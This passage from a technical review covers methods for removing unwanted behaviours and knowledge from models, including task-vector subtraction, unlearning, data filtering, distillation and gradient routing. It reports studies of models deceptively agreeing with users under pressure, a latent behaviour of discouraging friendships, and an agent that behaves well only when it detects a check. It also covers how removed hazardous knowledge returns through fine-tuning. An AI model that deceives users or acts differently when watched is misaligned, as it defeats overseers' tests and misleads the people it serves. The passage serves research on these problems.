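Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing*, consider overlapping tasks in a one-layer transformer that sorts inputs into two classes. Each task depends on one telltale pattern, and the number α measures how similar two tasks' patterns are, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The edited model, θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂, is meant to keep task 1 and lose task 2. They prove that for unrelated tasks, any λ of zero or below works as long as its magnitude isn't too large. For opposed tasks, a range of negative λ works. For closely aligned tasks, they find no λ that works.

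They also tested this on images of handwritten digits colored red or green. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, and the experimenters varied how well color predicted the answer.

| Relation between the tasks | Best λ for removing task 2 | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0.0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Opposed | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

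In the aligned case, the best option was to leave out task 2's vector, and the model still got 90.5 percent on task 2 because task 1 had taught it the same thing. The opposed case is the greatest apparent success, but it deserves some suspicion because the model got only 5 percent right, while a model that had forgotten a two-way choice should get about half right by guessing. To score that low, the model must be reliably using some cue to give the wrong answer. The cue is presumably color, which task 1 had taught it to read the other way around.

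Many pairs of values that developers would want to separate are probably aligned in this sense. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent and refusing to explain a drug dose to a nurse both depend on whatever makes a request sound dangerous. Sycophancy and ordinary politeness also overlap considerably. If the theory carries over to large models, subtraction will be least useful for the most important distinctions. Li and colleagues estimate α by comparing the outputs of the two fine-tuned models on both test sets, so an engineer can easily check how closely two behaviors align before editing anything.

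### Side effects in robot policies

The most thorough test of side effects so far involves robot skills. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their main model had learned ten household-style tasks in simulation, such as opening a drawer. For each task, they trained a separate expert from a shared starting point and subtracted its task vector from the ten-task model. They then ran each edited model twenty times on each of the ten tasks.

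At full strength, five of the ten subtractions worked roughly as hoped, cutting the target skill's success rate to 15 percent or less while the other skills kept 58 percent of their original success rate on average. Three subtractions failed to remove the target skill, and in two of those the robot still succeeded at it every time. The last two removed the target skill but also every other skill. Increasing the strength didn't solve the problem for the three remaining skills, because they only disappeared at a scale of 1.25 or more, and by 1.5 the robot could do nothing.

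Wang and colleagues picked the best scale for each of the five good cases and tested again from starting positions they hadn't used for tuning. The target skill never succeeded in twenty attempts for any of the five, though that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 16 percent. Measured on the target alone, all five edits would have counted as successes, but the other skills kept an average of 52 percent of their original success, ranging from 78 percent for the best edit to 4 percent for the worst. Four of the five edits wiped out at least one skill with no obvious connection to the target.

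Part of the reason is that a robot acts on the results of its own earlier actions, so small errors in each movement can build up into a failed task. Tests that score one output at a time don't measure this buildup. Software agents that work through long tasks have a similar problem, which is a reason to be wary of clean results from single-answer tests.

The damage was also hard to predict. A common shortcut is to compute the cosine between two task vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ilharco and colleagues had found that vectors for different tasks are usually nearly at right angles, and suspected that this is why they combine well. But two vectors at right angles can still affect the same computation. In the robot study, the average cosine was between 0.01 and 0.02 for all four sets of tasks, yet average success on the skills that were supposed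 to survive ranged from 6 to 62 percent across those sets. Some of the higher figures came from edits that had failed to remove anything.

Subtracting several skills was even worse. Removing two at once left the remaining skills at 10 percent, and removing three or more left nothing, even though Wang and colleagues had scaled the vectors down to compensate. Removing them one after another didn't help. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024), a survey, also notes that task vectors can become unstable over repeated rounds of removal. These findings are a concern for an overseer who expects to withdraw behaviors one at a time over a model's lifetime.

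Subtracting the drawer vector reduced the robot's success at opening drawers to zero, but adding it also cut success, to 50 percent. This suggests that the vector does not simply contain the skill. The model seems to have been finely balanced along that direction, so that moving the weights either way does harm, though subtraction does far more. Brief retraining restored the skill much faster than a model that had never learned it could pick it up, so the subtraction had apparently masked the skill.

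Negation's one advantage is that it needs no data at the time of removal and takes less than a second once the experts exist. When used to remove the drawer skill, it lowered the average success rate on the other nine skills from 93.3 percent to 73.9 percent. A method that raises the loss on the drawer task while keeping it low on the rest left that average at 88.3 percent, but a similar method left it at 66.1 percent, and plain gradient ascent reduced it to zero. Retraining without the drawer task gave 95.6 percent.

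### Subtracting one model's behavior from another

Ordinary negation works only between models with the same architecture and starting weights, since otherwise their weights don't correspond one to one. Park and Cho avoid this limit by recording how fine-tuning changes a model's outputs instead of its weights. They take a set of pictures and a set of captions and record how much fine-tuning raises or lowers the model's similarity score for each pair. This table has the same shape for every model. To remove the task from a different model, they flip the signs in the table and solve for a matrix A such that multiplying the model's picture representation by (I + A) produces those changes, where I is the identity matrix. They then fold (I + A) into the end of the network.

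Across six families of vision-language models and eight image tasks, subtracting at full strength lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the target task, 4.5 on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. Half strength gave a better trade-off, with drops of 23.0 points on the target, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Past full strength, the edit stopped being selective. As it approached complete erasure, the last eight points of forgetting came with a 25-point drop on the control.

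Removals can transfer between models, which suggests that learning a task changes different models in partly the same way. The tables for one task in two different models had an average cosine of 0.47, against 0.23 for two different tasks in one model. But the transfer doesn't show that the task has its own place in the weights, because the edit changes only the end of the network. The earlier layers still compute what they did before, presumably including most of what the target task needs. When Park and Cho applied the method within a single model, it removed more of the target than ordinary weight negation did and lowered the CIFAR-100 score by 2.7 points instead of 13.4, although it did somewhat worse on ImageNet. So an edit can be fairly selective without changing the weights where the model learned the behavior.

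### Traits closer to values

*Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing that researchers have applied negation to untruthfulness, toxicity, social bias and hallucination. These tests tend to be small and to use old models.

Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi's *Bias Vector* (2024) trained three small language models, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, on text containing social stereotypes and subtracted the resulting vectors. The bias score fell by 0.177 on average, though subtracting at large scales damaged general ability, as in other studies. The average could fall even if one kind of bias increased. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. It studies edits to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) rather than its weights, but an overseer who subtracts a bias vector would be wise to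 check the other biases too.

Toxicity may also be unusually easy to remove. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) calls it a less challenging target than social bias, which is plausible because a single sentence can be recognizably toxic, while a bias often shows only when one compares how a model treats different groups. If toxicity is easier, the 0.8 percent from the GPT-2 experiment is a poor guide to what negation would do for political even-handedness. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2026) describe their work as the first systematic study of how task vectors influence demographic biases, which suggests that there is still little evidence on the question.

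The best evidence that a raw vector holds more than the intended trait comes from *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), which trains an "expert" adapter on good instruction data and an "anti-expert" adapter on toxic instruction data. Both learn to follow instructions, but only the anti-expert learns to be toxic. The method estimates what the two adapters share, treats that as general ability, and subtracts only the rest of the anti-expert. On 200 test instructions, this reduced toxicity more than subtracting the whole anti-expert did. Separating out the shared part would not have helped if the anti-expert had held only toxicity.

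The same idea would partly help with honesty. A developer could train one copy to lie and another to tell the truth on the same questions, then subtract the difference between their task vectors, so that whatever both copies learned about the topics and the format cancels out. Any other systematic difference between the two sets of answers would remain in the vector along with honesty. If the truthful answers are also longer and more hedged, the developer won't be able to tell whether a drop in lying after the subtraction came from the change in honesty, length or hedging.

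## Unlearning a behavior that was not kept separate

A developer who stores a behavior in an adapter has to anticipate that someone may want to remove it. Developers usually don't, and they discover the behavior after release, when gradient descent has already mixed it with everything else in the weights. Unlearning methods try to remove the behavior at that point. They need forget data (examples of what should go) and usually retain data (examples of what should stay), but they don't require any changes to the original training run. If they worked well, there would be little reason to accept the restrictions of separable training.

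### Exact unlearning and SISA

The strictest standard for unlearning is a comparison with models retrained without the unwanted data. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data give different weights, so *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines the standard in terms of distributions. Unlearning is exact if models trained on all the data and then put through the unlearning method have the same distribution as models trained without the unwanted data. Approximate unlearning requires only that a model's outputs resemble those of a retrained one.

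Retraining from scratch is exact by definition, but it takes too much compute for most developers to do after every complaint. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the compute needed. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Each shard is divided into slices, which the developer introduces one after another, saving a checkpoint before each new slice. Suppose a million examples fill 20 shards, each with 50 slices of a thousand examples. If someone withdraws an example from slice 41 of shard 7, the other 19 models stay as they are. The developer restores the seventh model to the checkpoint before slice 41 and repeats the training from there without the example.

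With those shard and slice counts, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two points. On ImageNet, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as retraining, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the top five) fell by 19 points because each model had seen only a twentieth of the data. Starting from a pretrained network reduced that drop to about two points.

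SISA works well for deleting one person's records, but a model rarely learns a value from only a handful of records. If 2,000 flattering answers are spread across the million examples, each shard gets about a hundred, and most shards have at least one in their first slice, so removing them all means retraining nearly everything. Putting all of a value's examples in one shard doesn't help either, because the other nineteen models would outvote the one trained on them. The developer also may not know which data to delete. OpenAI suspected that users' ratings had made GPT-4o sycophantic, but the model also learned from those ratings whatever else users liked.

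Training in stages makes the standard even harder to meet. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that the result of unlearning with only gradients computed on the forget data depends on the order of the earlier training stages. A method that ignores this order therefore can't match retraining in every case. The one-weight model had a similar problem, since what it learned in stage two depended on the weight's value after stage one.

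### Gradient ascent and representation misdirection

Approximate methods fine-tune the finished model instead. Gradient ascent, which raises the usual loss on the forget data, wrecked GPT-2 in the toxicity experiment, so most engineers add retain data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the combined loss:

loss = −(loss on forget data) + α × (loss on retain data)

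Each training step lowers this total. When α is zero, the method is plain gradient ascent. A larger α better protects the model's other abilities but weakens forgetting, so engineers try several values and keep the one with the best trade-off.

The forget term in this formula still has no limit, but a popular replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), levels off. In the simplest setting, NPO's loss is 2 log(1 + r), where r is the probability of an unwanted answer divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss starts at 1.39 and falls toward a lower limit of zero, reaching 0.02 when the answer is a hundred times less likely, so its effect on the weights fades.

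Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the numbers inside the network. The engineer picks a layer, draws a random direction u and fixes a length c. Training then minimizes two squared distances, which Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write out for each token t:

forget term = ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain term = ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

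h(t) is the layer's internal state in the model under training, and h₀(t) is the state in a frozen copy of the original. On forget data, the first term pulls the state toward the same meaningless vector for every text. On retain data, the second term keeps the state close to h₀(t). The later layers then receive something close to noise when the text is about virology and their normal input when it is about cooking.

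A network can satisfy this loss without losing any of its knowledge of virology, by learning to recognize the subject and overwrite its internal state when the subject comes up. Gradient ascent has the same weakness because its loss also doesn't measure what the weights still contain, so a model can lower the probability of a fact by learning not to state it.

### How much comes back after unlearning

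Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned all of them in Llama 3 8B. They then trained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had removed the remaining facts from the weights, training on the others should not bring them back.

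Most of the unlearned facts came back after the model was trained on other facts. Deeb and Roger measure recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by that of the original model after the same training. For facts from pretraining, the ratio was at least 88 percent with gradient ascent plus retain data, with RMU, and with a method that trains on wrong answers. The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because correct guesses count toward it. If the original model gets 60 percent on four-way questions, a model that has forgotten everything would still have a ratio of 42 percent from guessing, though this is far below 88 percent.

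Two of the three methods worked better on facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but for the other two methods the ratio stayed under 35 percent, barely above the 31 percent accuracy of a model that had never seen the birthdays. This is mildly encouraging for values, which developers shape largely after pretraining. But the result comes from one dataset of arbitrary dates, and a model learns much about flattery and lying from its pretraining text.

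*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), by Łucki and colleagues, measured recovery after less further training and also found that unlearning had left knowledge in place. Newer results are mostly similar. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), suppressed biological knowledge came back for every unlearning method tried, and fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) repeated Deeb and Roger's approach with 18 concepts, training on passages that did not contain the answers to the test questions. For RMU and another method, accuracy had finished recovering by the second pass through the passages. Some methods do slow recovery. The one in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted it better than gradient ascent or NPO, though not as well as retraining.

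A low recovery figure can reflect damage to the model rather than successful unlearning. In *Less is More* (2026), a model unlearned by gradient ascent regained nothing because the unlearning had already ruined it.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that some of these tests put so much new information into the model that they teach it the knowledge again. One way to address this is to use unrelated facts, as Deeb and Roger did. Another is to use a control model, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had a very good one in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable.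 Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when both models were then trained on the same Korean text, the bilingual one learned it much faster, and re-teaching can't explain the difference because both models received the same training.

So an overseer can't certify removal by observing the model's behavior, however thoroughly. It would still help to predict how further training will bring back the removed knowledge, without running that training. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tries to do this by measuring how accessible the knowledge remains inside the unlearned model. This measure had a correlation of only 0.35 with how much knowledge later returned, but it was better at ranking how quickly the knowledge returned (a correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps).

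The behavior probably returns quickly because unlearning moves the weights only a short way. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks trained on logical clauses and found that an erased clause could reappear after fine-tuning on unrelated ones. The fine-tuning had moved the weights almost straight back along the path of the erasure. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model might therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

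### Filtering the data, or starting from fresh weights

If the problem is that the old weights survive unlearning, a developer can keep the knowledge out of them from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. Their filter first searched for listed terms, and more than 90 percent of documents passed this step. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then judged the rest. The filtering took less than one percent of the computation used for training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining set.

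The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not change their biothreat scores, but the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles internal states. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

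The larger drawback of filtering is that developers have to do it before pretraining. A developer who discovers a problem afterward has to pretrain again, and a filtered model can't serve a vaccine researcher who needs the information the filter removed. Deletable modules like those Roland and colleagues trained are an attempt to avoid having to choose before pretraining what to leave out.

Lee and colleagues offer a remedy for a model that has already been trained. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then distill the result by training a new, randomly initialized network to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities on a large body of unlabeled text. Because the new network learns only from these outputs, it doesn't copy capabilities that unlearning hid but left in the old weights. In the Korean experiment, and in another that removed multiplication and division while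 keeping addition and subtraction, the distilled models relearned far more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

This amounts to training a model from scratch, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

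At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 with β = 1 it is a newly initialized network. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α gives more resistance but requires more computation. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

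Results on a real model were weaker. When used to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 5 percent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to undertraining, because their budget limited distillation to 0.015 percent as much text as the model had originally seen. They may well be right, but confirming it would require a larger run.

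Distillation can also preserve traces of a value that unlearning was meant to remove. The new network learns to do whatever the unlearned model still does, so if some flattery remains after unlearning, the new network learns it along with abilities such as grammar.

### From facts to dispositions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their result extends to propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Two other groups had filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning either. They suspect that precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents and is hard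 to reinvent, while rudeness requires no special knowledge. If so, filtering pretraining data does little to prevent unwanted values, even though it is the most durable method for removing facts.

RMU's method also transfers poorly. When Atil and colleagues applied an objective built for hazardous knowledge to toxicity, toxic output fell by only 2 to 3 percent. They then trained a toxicity detector at many layers and found that its direction changed considerably from one layer to the next. An objective that targeted several layers at once lowered toxicity by 6 to 24 percent, still leaving most of it.

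*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) is the most direct test of unlearning on something like honesty. It uses two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1 below). Both answer a question correctly when asked neutrally but endorse a user's wrong answer when the system prompt tells them to please the user. Unlearning has to remove this behavior without removing the knowledge, so the forget data pair the same question in both settings and include only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally and incorrectly under pressure.

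Tang and Khanna compared several ways of using the pairs. NPO trains the model to make the deceptive answer less likely. Another method trains the model to give its neutral reasoning and answer in the pressured setting. Their own method, PACT, does the same but adds a sentence to the reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and declines to follow it. PACT also trains on ordinary system prompts as retain data. To check for side effects, they counted how many of 30 secrets, such as a surprise party, the model kept when asked to.

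| Method | Deceptive answers, R1 | Deceptive answers, QwQ | Secrets kept, R1 | Secrets kept, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 66.6% | 28 | 27 |
| NPO | 25.0% | 2.5% | 25 | 18 |
| Neutral answers as targets | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25 | 28 |

Training on neutral answers removed the deception by teaching the models to ignore their instructions. They revealed secrets and broke harmless formatting rules, but their mathematics and general knowledge scores barely changed, so checking only those scores would have missed the problem. NPO's low figure for QwQ is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the flagged answers that Tang and Khanna audited still flattered the user and left out only the false statement.

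Further training can undo PACT's unlearning of deception. After ten steps on deceptive examples, the share of answers flagged as deceptive rose from 3 percent to between 59 and 75 percent in QwQ, and from 7 to about 78 percent in R1, compared with 71 and 63 percent before unlearning. But a hundred steps on honest answers left the removal nearly intact in a version trained on neutral answers, so routine fine-tuning may be less likely to restore deception than to restore unlearned facts. Tang and Khanna could make the removal withstand the ten steps by simulating them during unlearning, but those models followed their instructions even less closely.

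The deception that returned may have been partly recovered and partly newly taught by the ten examples. Deeb and Roger's test can't separate the two, because it depends on facts that don't help a model learn one another, whereas ten examples of deception teach deception in general. Tang and Khanna gave the same ten examples to the original models and looked at questions that these models had answered honestly. Only 44 percent of those answers became deceptive in QwQ and 31 percent in R1, which suggests that the unlearned models were partly recovering their old behavior. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the questions a model first answered honestly are probably the ones on which it is hardest to make it deceive.

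All of these methods trained a rank-16 LoRA and left the base model unchanged. Tang and Khanna call the result removal, but the LoRA only suppressed the deception, and detaching it would fully restore the original behavior.

Testers can also check for a fact by asking about it, but a disposition may appear only under conditions that no one thought to test. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a case in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained two open models on documents about invented characters, one of whom, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. In testing afterwards, the models did not discourage anyone from having friends. After fine-tuning on the duck style alone, they began urging users to let their friendships lapse. For three such characters, the behavior that the fine-tuning left out rose from 0 percent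 of answers to between 23 and 93 percent. Fine-tuning on a style or interest that only resembled the character's produced it in at most 10 percent of answers.

Unlearning worked when Hahm and colleagues applied NPO to the hidden behavior before the later fine-tuning, and the behavior stayed at 0 percent. But they had to know what to put in the forget data, and a developer would have no reason to suspect a behavior that never appears. Searching the training documents might not help either. In another experiment, one set of documents linked the duck style to discouraging friendships, and a second linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. Fine-tuning on the duck style then made the model recommend whisky in 64 percent of answers, although no document mentioned both the duck style and whisky.

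## Assigning knowledge to chosen parts during pretraining

If developers know before pretraining what they may later need to remove, they can choose where in the network the model will learn it. If the knowledge stays there, nobody has to search the finished weights for it. Researchers have tried this mostly with subjects such as virology and with the topics of children's stories, though one small early experiment dealt with a behavior.

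### How gradient routing works

Each training step has two halves. In the forward pass, the network processes an example and produces a loss. In the backward pass, the software works back from the loss through the layers and computes the gradient for every weight. Gradient routing, as Cloud and colleagues designed it, leaves the forward pass alone and alters the backward pass with a mask, a list of numbers that depends on the type of example. The mask takes one line of code after a layer:

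x = m × act + (1 − m) × stopgrad(act)

Here act is the layer's output and m is the mask. The stopgrad function returns its input unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant during the backward pass. The two terms always add up to act, so the next layer receives the same input as it would without the mask. But the gradient flowing back into the layer is multiplied by m. At m = 1 the layer learns as usual, and at m = 0 it learns nothing from the example. A negative m trains the masked neurons to make the prediction worse.

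Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and the developer reserves 50 for virology. On virology text, the mask is 1 for those 50 and 0 for the other 950. On other text, it is 1 for all 1,000. All 1,000 neurons help predict every word, but training on virology text adjusts only the weights feeding the reserved 50.

To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand: add neurons with random starting weights to some of the layers.
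2. Route: train the model from scratch, using the mask to direct learning from selected words in the forget data to the new neurons.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

The first test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total. The more common a word was in these stories relative to the others, the stronger its mask. "Tree" got the full mask, "bird" a weaker one and "room" none. The repair took 64 ordinary stories and usually no more than two training steps. In a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing, deleting them made almost no difference, so the routing had put the knowledge of trees in those neurons.

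The ablated model still differed from one that had never read about trees, because deleting the neurons had damaged its ability to write about them. Given an opening line about a big oak tree, it wrote broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." A model trained without the tree stories continued the same line fluently, though it treated the oak as a character named Bob.

The virology experiment used a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words and word fragments, including "virus," "RNA" and "vaccine," to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each word's internal state separately. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on general text (by 1.939) than on virology text (by 1.687). The damage was greater on virology only after 32 steps of repair on general text. They then tried to restore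 the virology knowledge by retraining on two virology examples. At the best point of that retraining, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology text, against 0.032 on general text.

Converted to perplexity, that is a rise of about 20 percent on virology and 3 percent on everything else. The effect is selective but modest, and two examples are a weak attack. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the measurement hardly changed the rise in virology loss (0.171 instead of 0.182), so the model had become worse at the subject and not only at those words.

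### Absorption

Surprisingly, routing 20 words moved a whole subject. Cloud and colleagues saw the same spread in an even simpler experiment, where they routed a single word, "California," to a single dimension of a model's internal state. That dimension also became closely tied to "Oregon," "Texas" and "Sacramento," which they had not routed, and adding one number to it made the model write about California.

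They call this absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps. First, the routed examples create features in the reserved region that are also useful for related examples. Those features then help predict the related examples, including the unlabeled ones, which reduces the error on them. With less error left, training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

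A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the right output for a virology text is 4, the reserved neurons contribute a, the rest of the network contributes b, and the loss is (a + b − 4)². Training on labeled examples has already brought a to 3.8, while b is 0. No mask applies to an unlabeled virology text, so b gets the gradient 2(3.8 − 4) = −0.4. If the reserved neurons had learned nothing, that gradient would have been −8. The rest of the network still learns from the unlabeled text, but only a twentieth as much at that step.

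Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering the data. With complete labels, a developer can discard every unwanted example, and in the story experiment this resisted retraining best. Expand, Route, Ablate did about as well as RMU once Cloud and colleagues allowed for its general loss of quality. But an example that a filter misses trains the whole network. When some of the tree stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering did, and more of the removal survived retraining on 64 tree stories. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of text routed.

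For absorption to work, the reserved part has to be running when the model trains on an unlabeled example. An older design called DEMix replaces each MLP layer with separate experts, one per domain, and runs only the expert that matches the label. An unlabeled tree story goes to the general expert, which learns about trees because the tree expert is switched off and can't reduce the error. In the story experiment, deleting DEMix's tree expert worked only when every tree story had a label. In all other cases, the model did better on tree stories after the deletion than before.

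### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing on something closer to a disposition. Their agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, one holding a diamond and another a ghost, and should go to the diamond. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one or has made 32 moves. However, they can check which one it reached in only some of the training episodes, and the agent can see which squares are subject to a check.

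With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent lost a point for reaching a ghost that someone would check and gained a point for reaching either square in any other case. It learned to avoid those ghosts but visit nearby ones that nobody would check, which is a small-scale example of a model behaving well only when it detects a test.

For gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent a diamond sub-network, a ghost sub-network, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When a check showed that the agent had reached a diamond, only the diamond sub-network learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favor it. When a check showed that the agent had reached a ghost, the ghost sub-network was trained in the same way. Unchecked episodes updated both sub-networks and the gate. After training, the researchers ran the agent on the diamond sub-network alone, and it headed for diamonds whether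 or not a check applied. With a 5 percent check rate, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with a 30 percent rate.

The method succeeded here on a behavior, which reward alone could not have done because most of the ghosts were hidden from the training process. But the experiment is tiny, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes it as a toy setting, with an agent of 273,000 parameters. The task also suits deletion unusually well, because walking to a diamond and walking to a ghost are complete skills that need the same moves, so either sub-network can play the whole game. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the agent to act coherently after the deletion, which is not guaranteed in general.

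### Masking parameters instead of activations

The original mask has a leak, which a network with two weights is enough to show. The first weight turns the input x into h = w₁x, and the second turns h into the output y = w₂h. If g is the rate at which the loss changes with y, the two gradients are

for w₂: g × h

for w₁: g × w₂ × x

A mask of zero on h stops the gradient from flowing back through h, so w₁ learns nothing. But w₂, the weight that reads from h, still learns from the forget example, because its gradient depends only on g and the value of h, and the mask changes neither. The mask also distorts the gradient for any earlier layer that would have received part of its gradient through h, even if the developer wanted that layer to learn.

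Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fix both problems with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero just before the update. Nothing leaks into w₂ if it is protected, and the reserved weights get the same gradient as in ordinary training. Confidently labeled forget examples update only the reserved weights. Confidently labeled retain examples run with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other examples train the whole model normally, which allows absorption.

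#### Measuring what leaks

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled. In one run, the unlabeled Spanish came to 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7 percent of that amount. This leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled. Larger models leaked less, though even the largest was very small by current standards.

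Shilov and colleagues also looked at gradients directly. With all masks switched off, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the others. This is what the absorption account, until then mostly a conjecture, predicts. The confirmation is incomplete because the ordinary weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

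The experiment hid labels at random, so its results overstate how well the method would work for values. A classifier for dishonest text would catch the blatant lies and miss the subtle ones. Whether the reserved part would also absorb the subtle lies depends on how similarly the network processes the two kinds. If a model processes a misleading omission quite differently from a false date, labels on false dates won't help much with omissions.

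#### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

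The paper reports each result as the amount of training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. On biology, the ablated SGTM model matched an ordinary model trained with about 1 percent of the compute, and the filtered models matched one trained with 4 or 5 percent. In the related sciences, SGTM lost the equivalent of 38 percent of the compute, compared with 7 percent for the weak filter and 67 percent for the strict one. On general topics, it lost about 6 percent (another figure in the paper gives 5 percent). The filtered models did better there because the compute freed by filtering went to training on additional general articles.

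Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model on biology. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, and the SGTM model needed 92 million. RMU was already known to be fragile, so filtering is the more informative comparison. The model trained on weakly filtered data needed 85 million tokens and the one trained on strictly filtered data needed 92 million, so deleting the reserved weights made biology about as hard to relearn as never training on the articles did.

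Part of that resistance could come from the SGTM model being slightly worse in general. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so all the models started equal on general topics. SGTM still took about as long as the weak filter to recover fully. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

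Even with the reserved weights attached, the SGTM model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15 percent of its training. It is therefore more accurate to say that SGTM mostly prevented the model from learning biology than that it stored biology somewhere removable. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights, and reserving more neurons, raised the attached model to the level an ordinary model reaches after 70 percent of its training. Deleting the reserved weights lowered that version to 12 percent. A value component would need something like this second version, because developers want the value to work for as long as the component stays in.

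### One module for each domain

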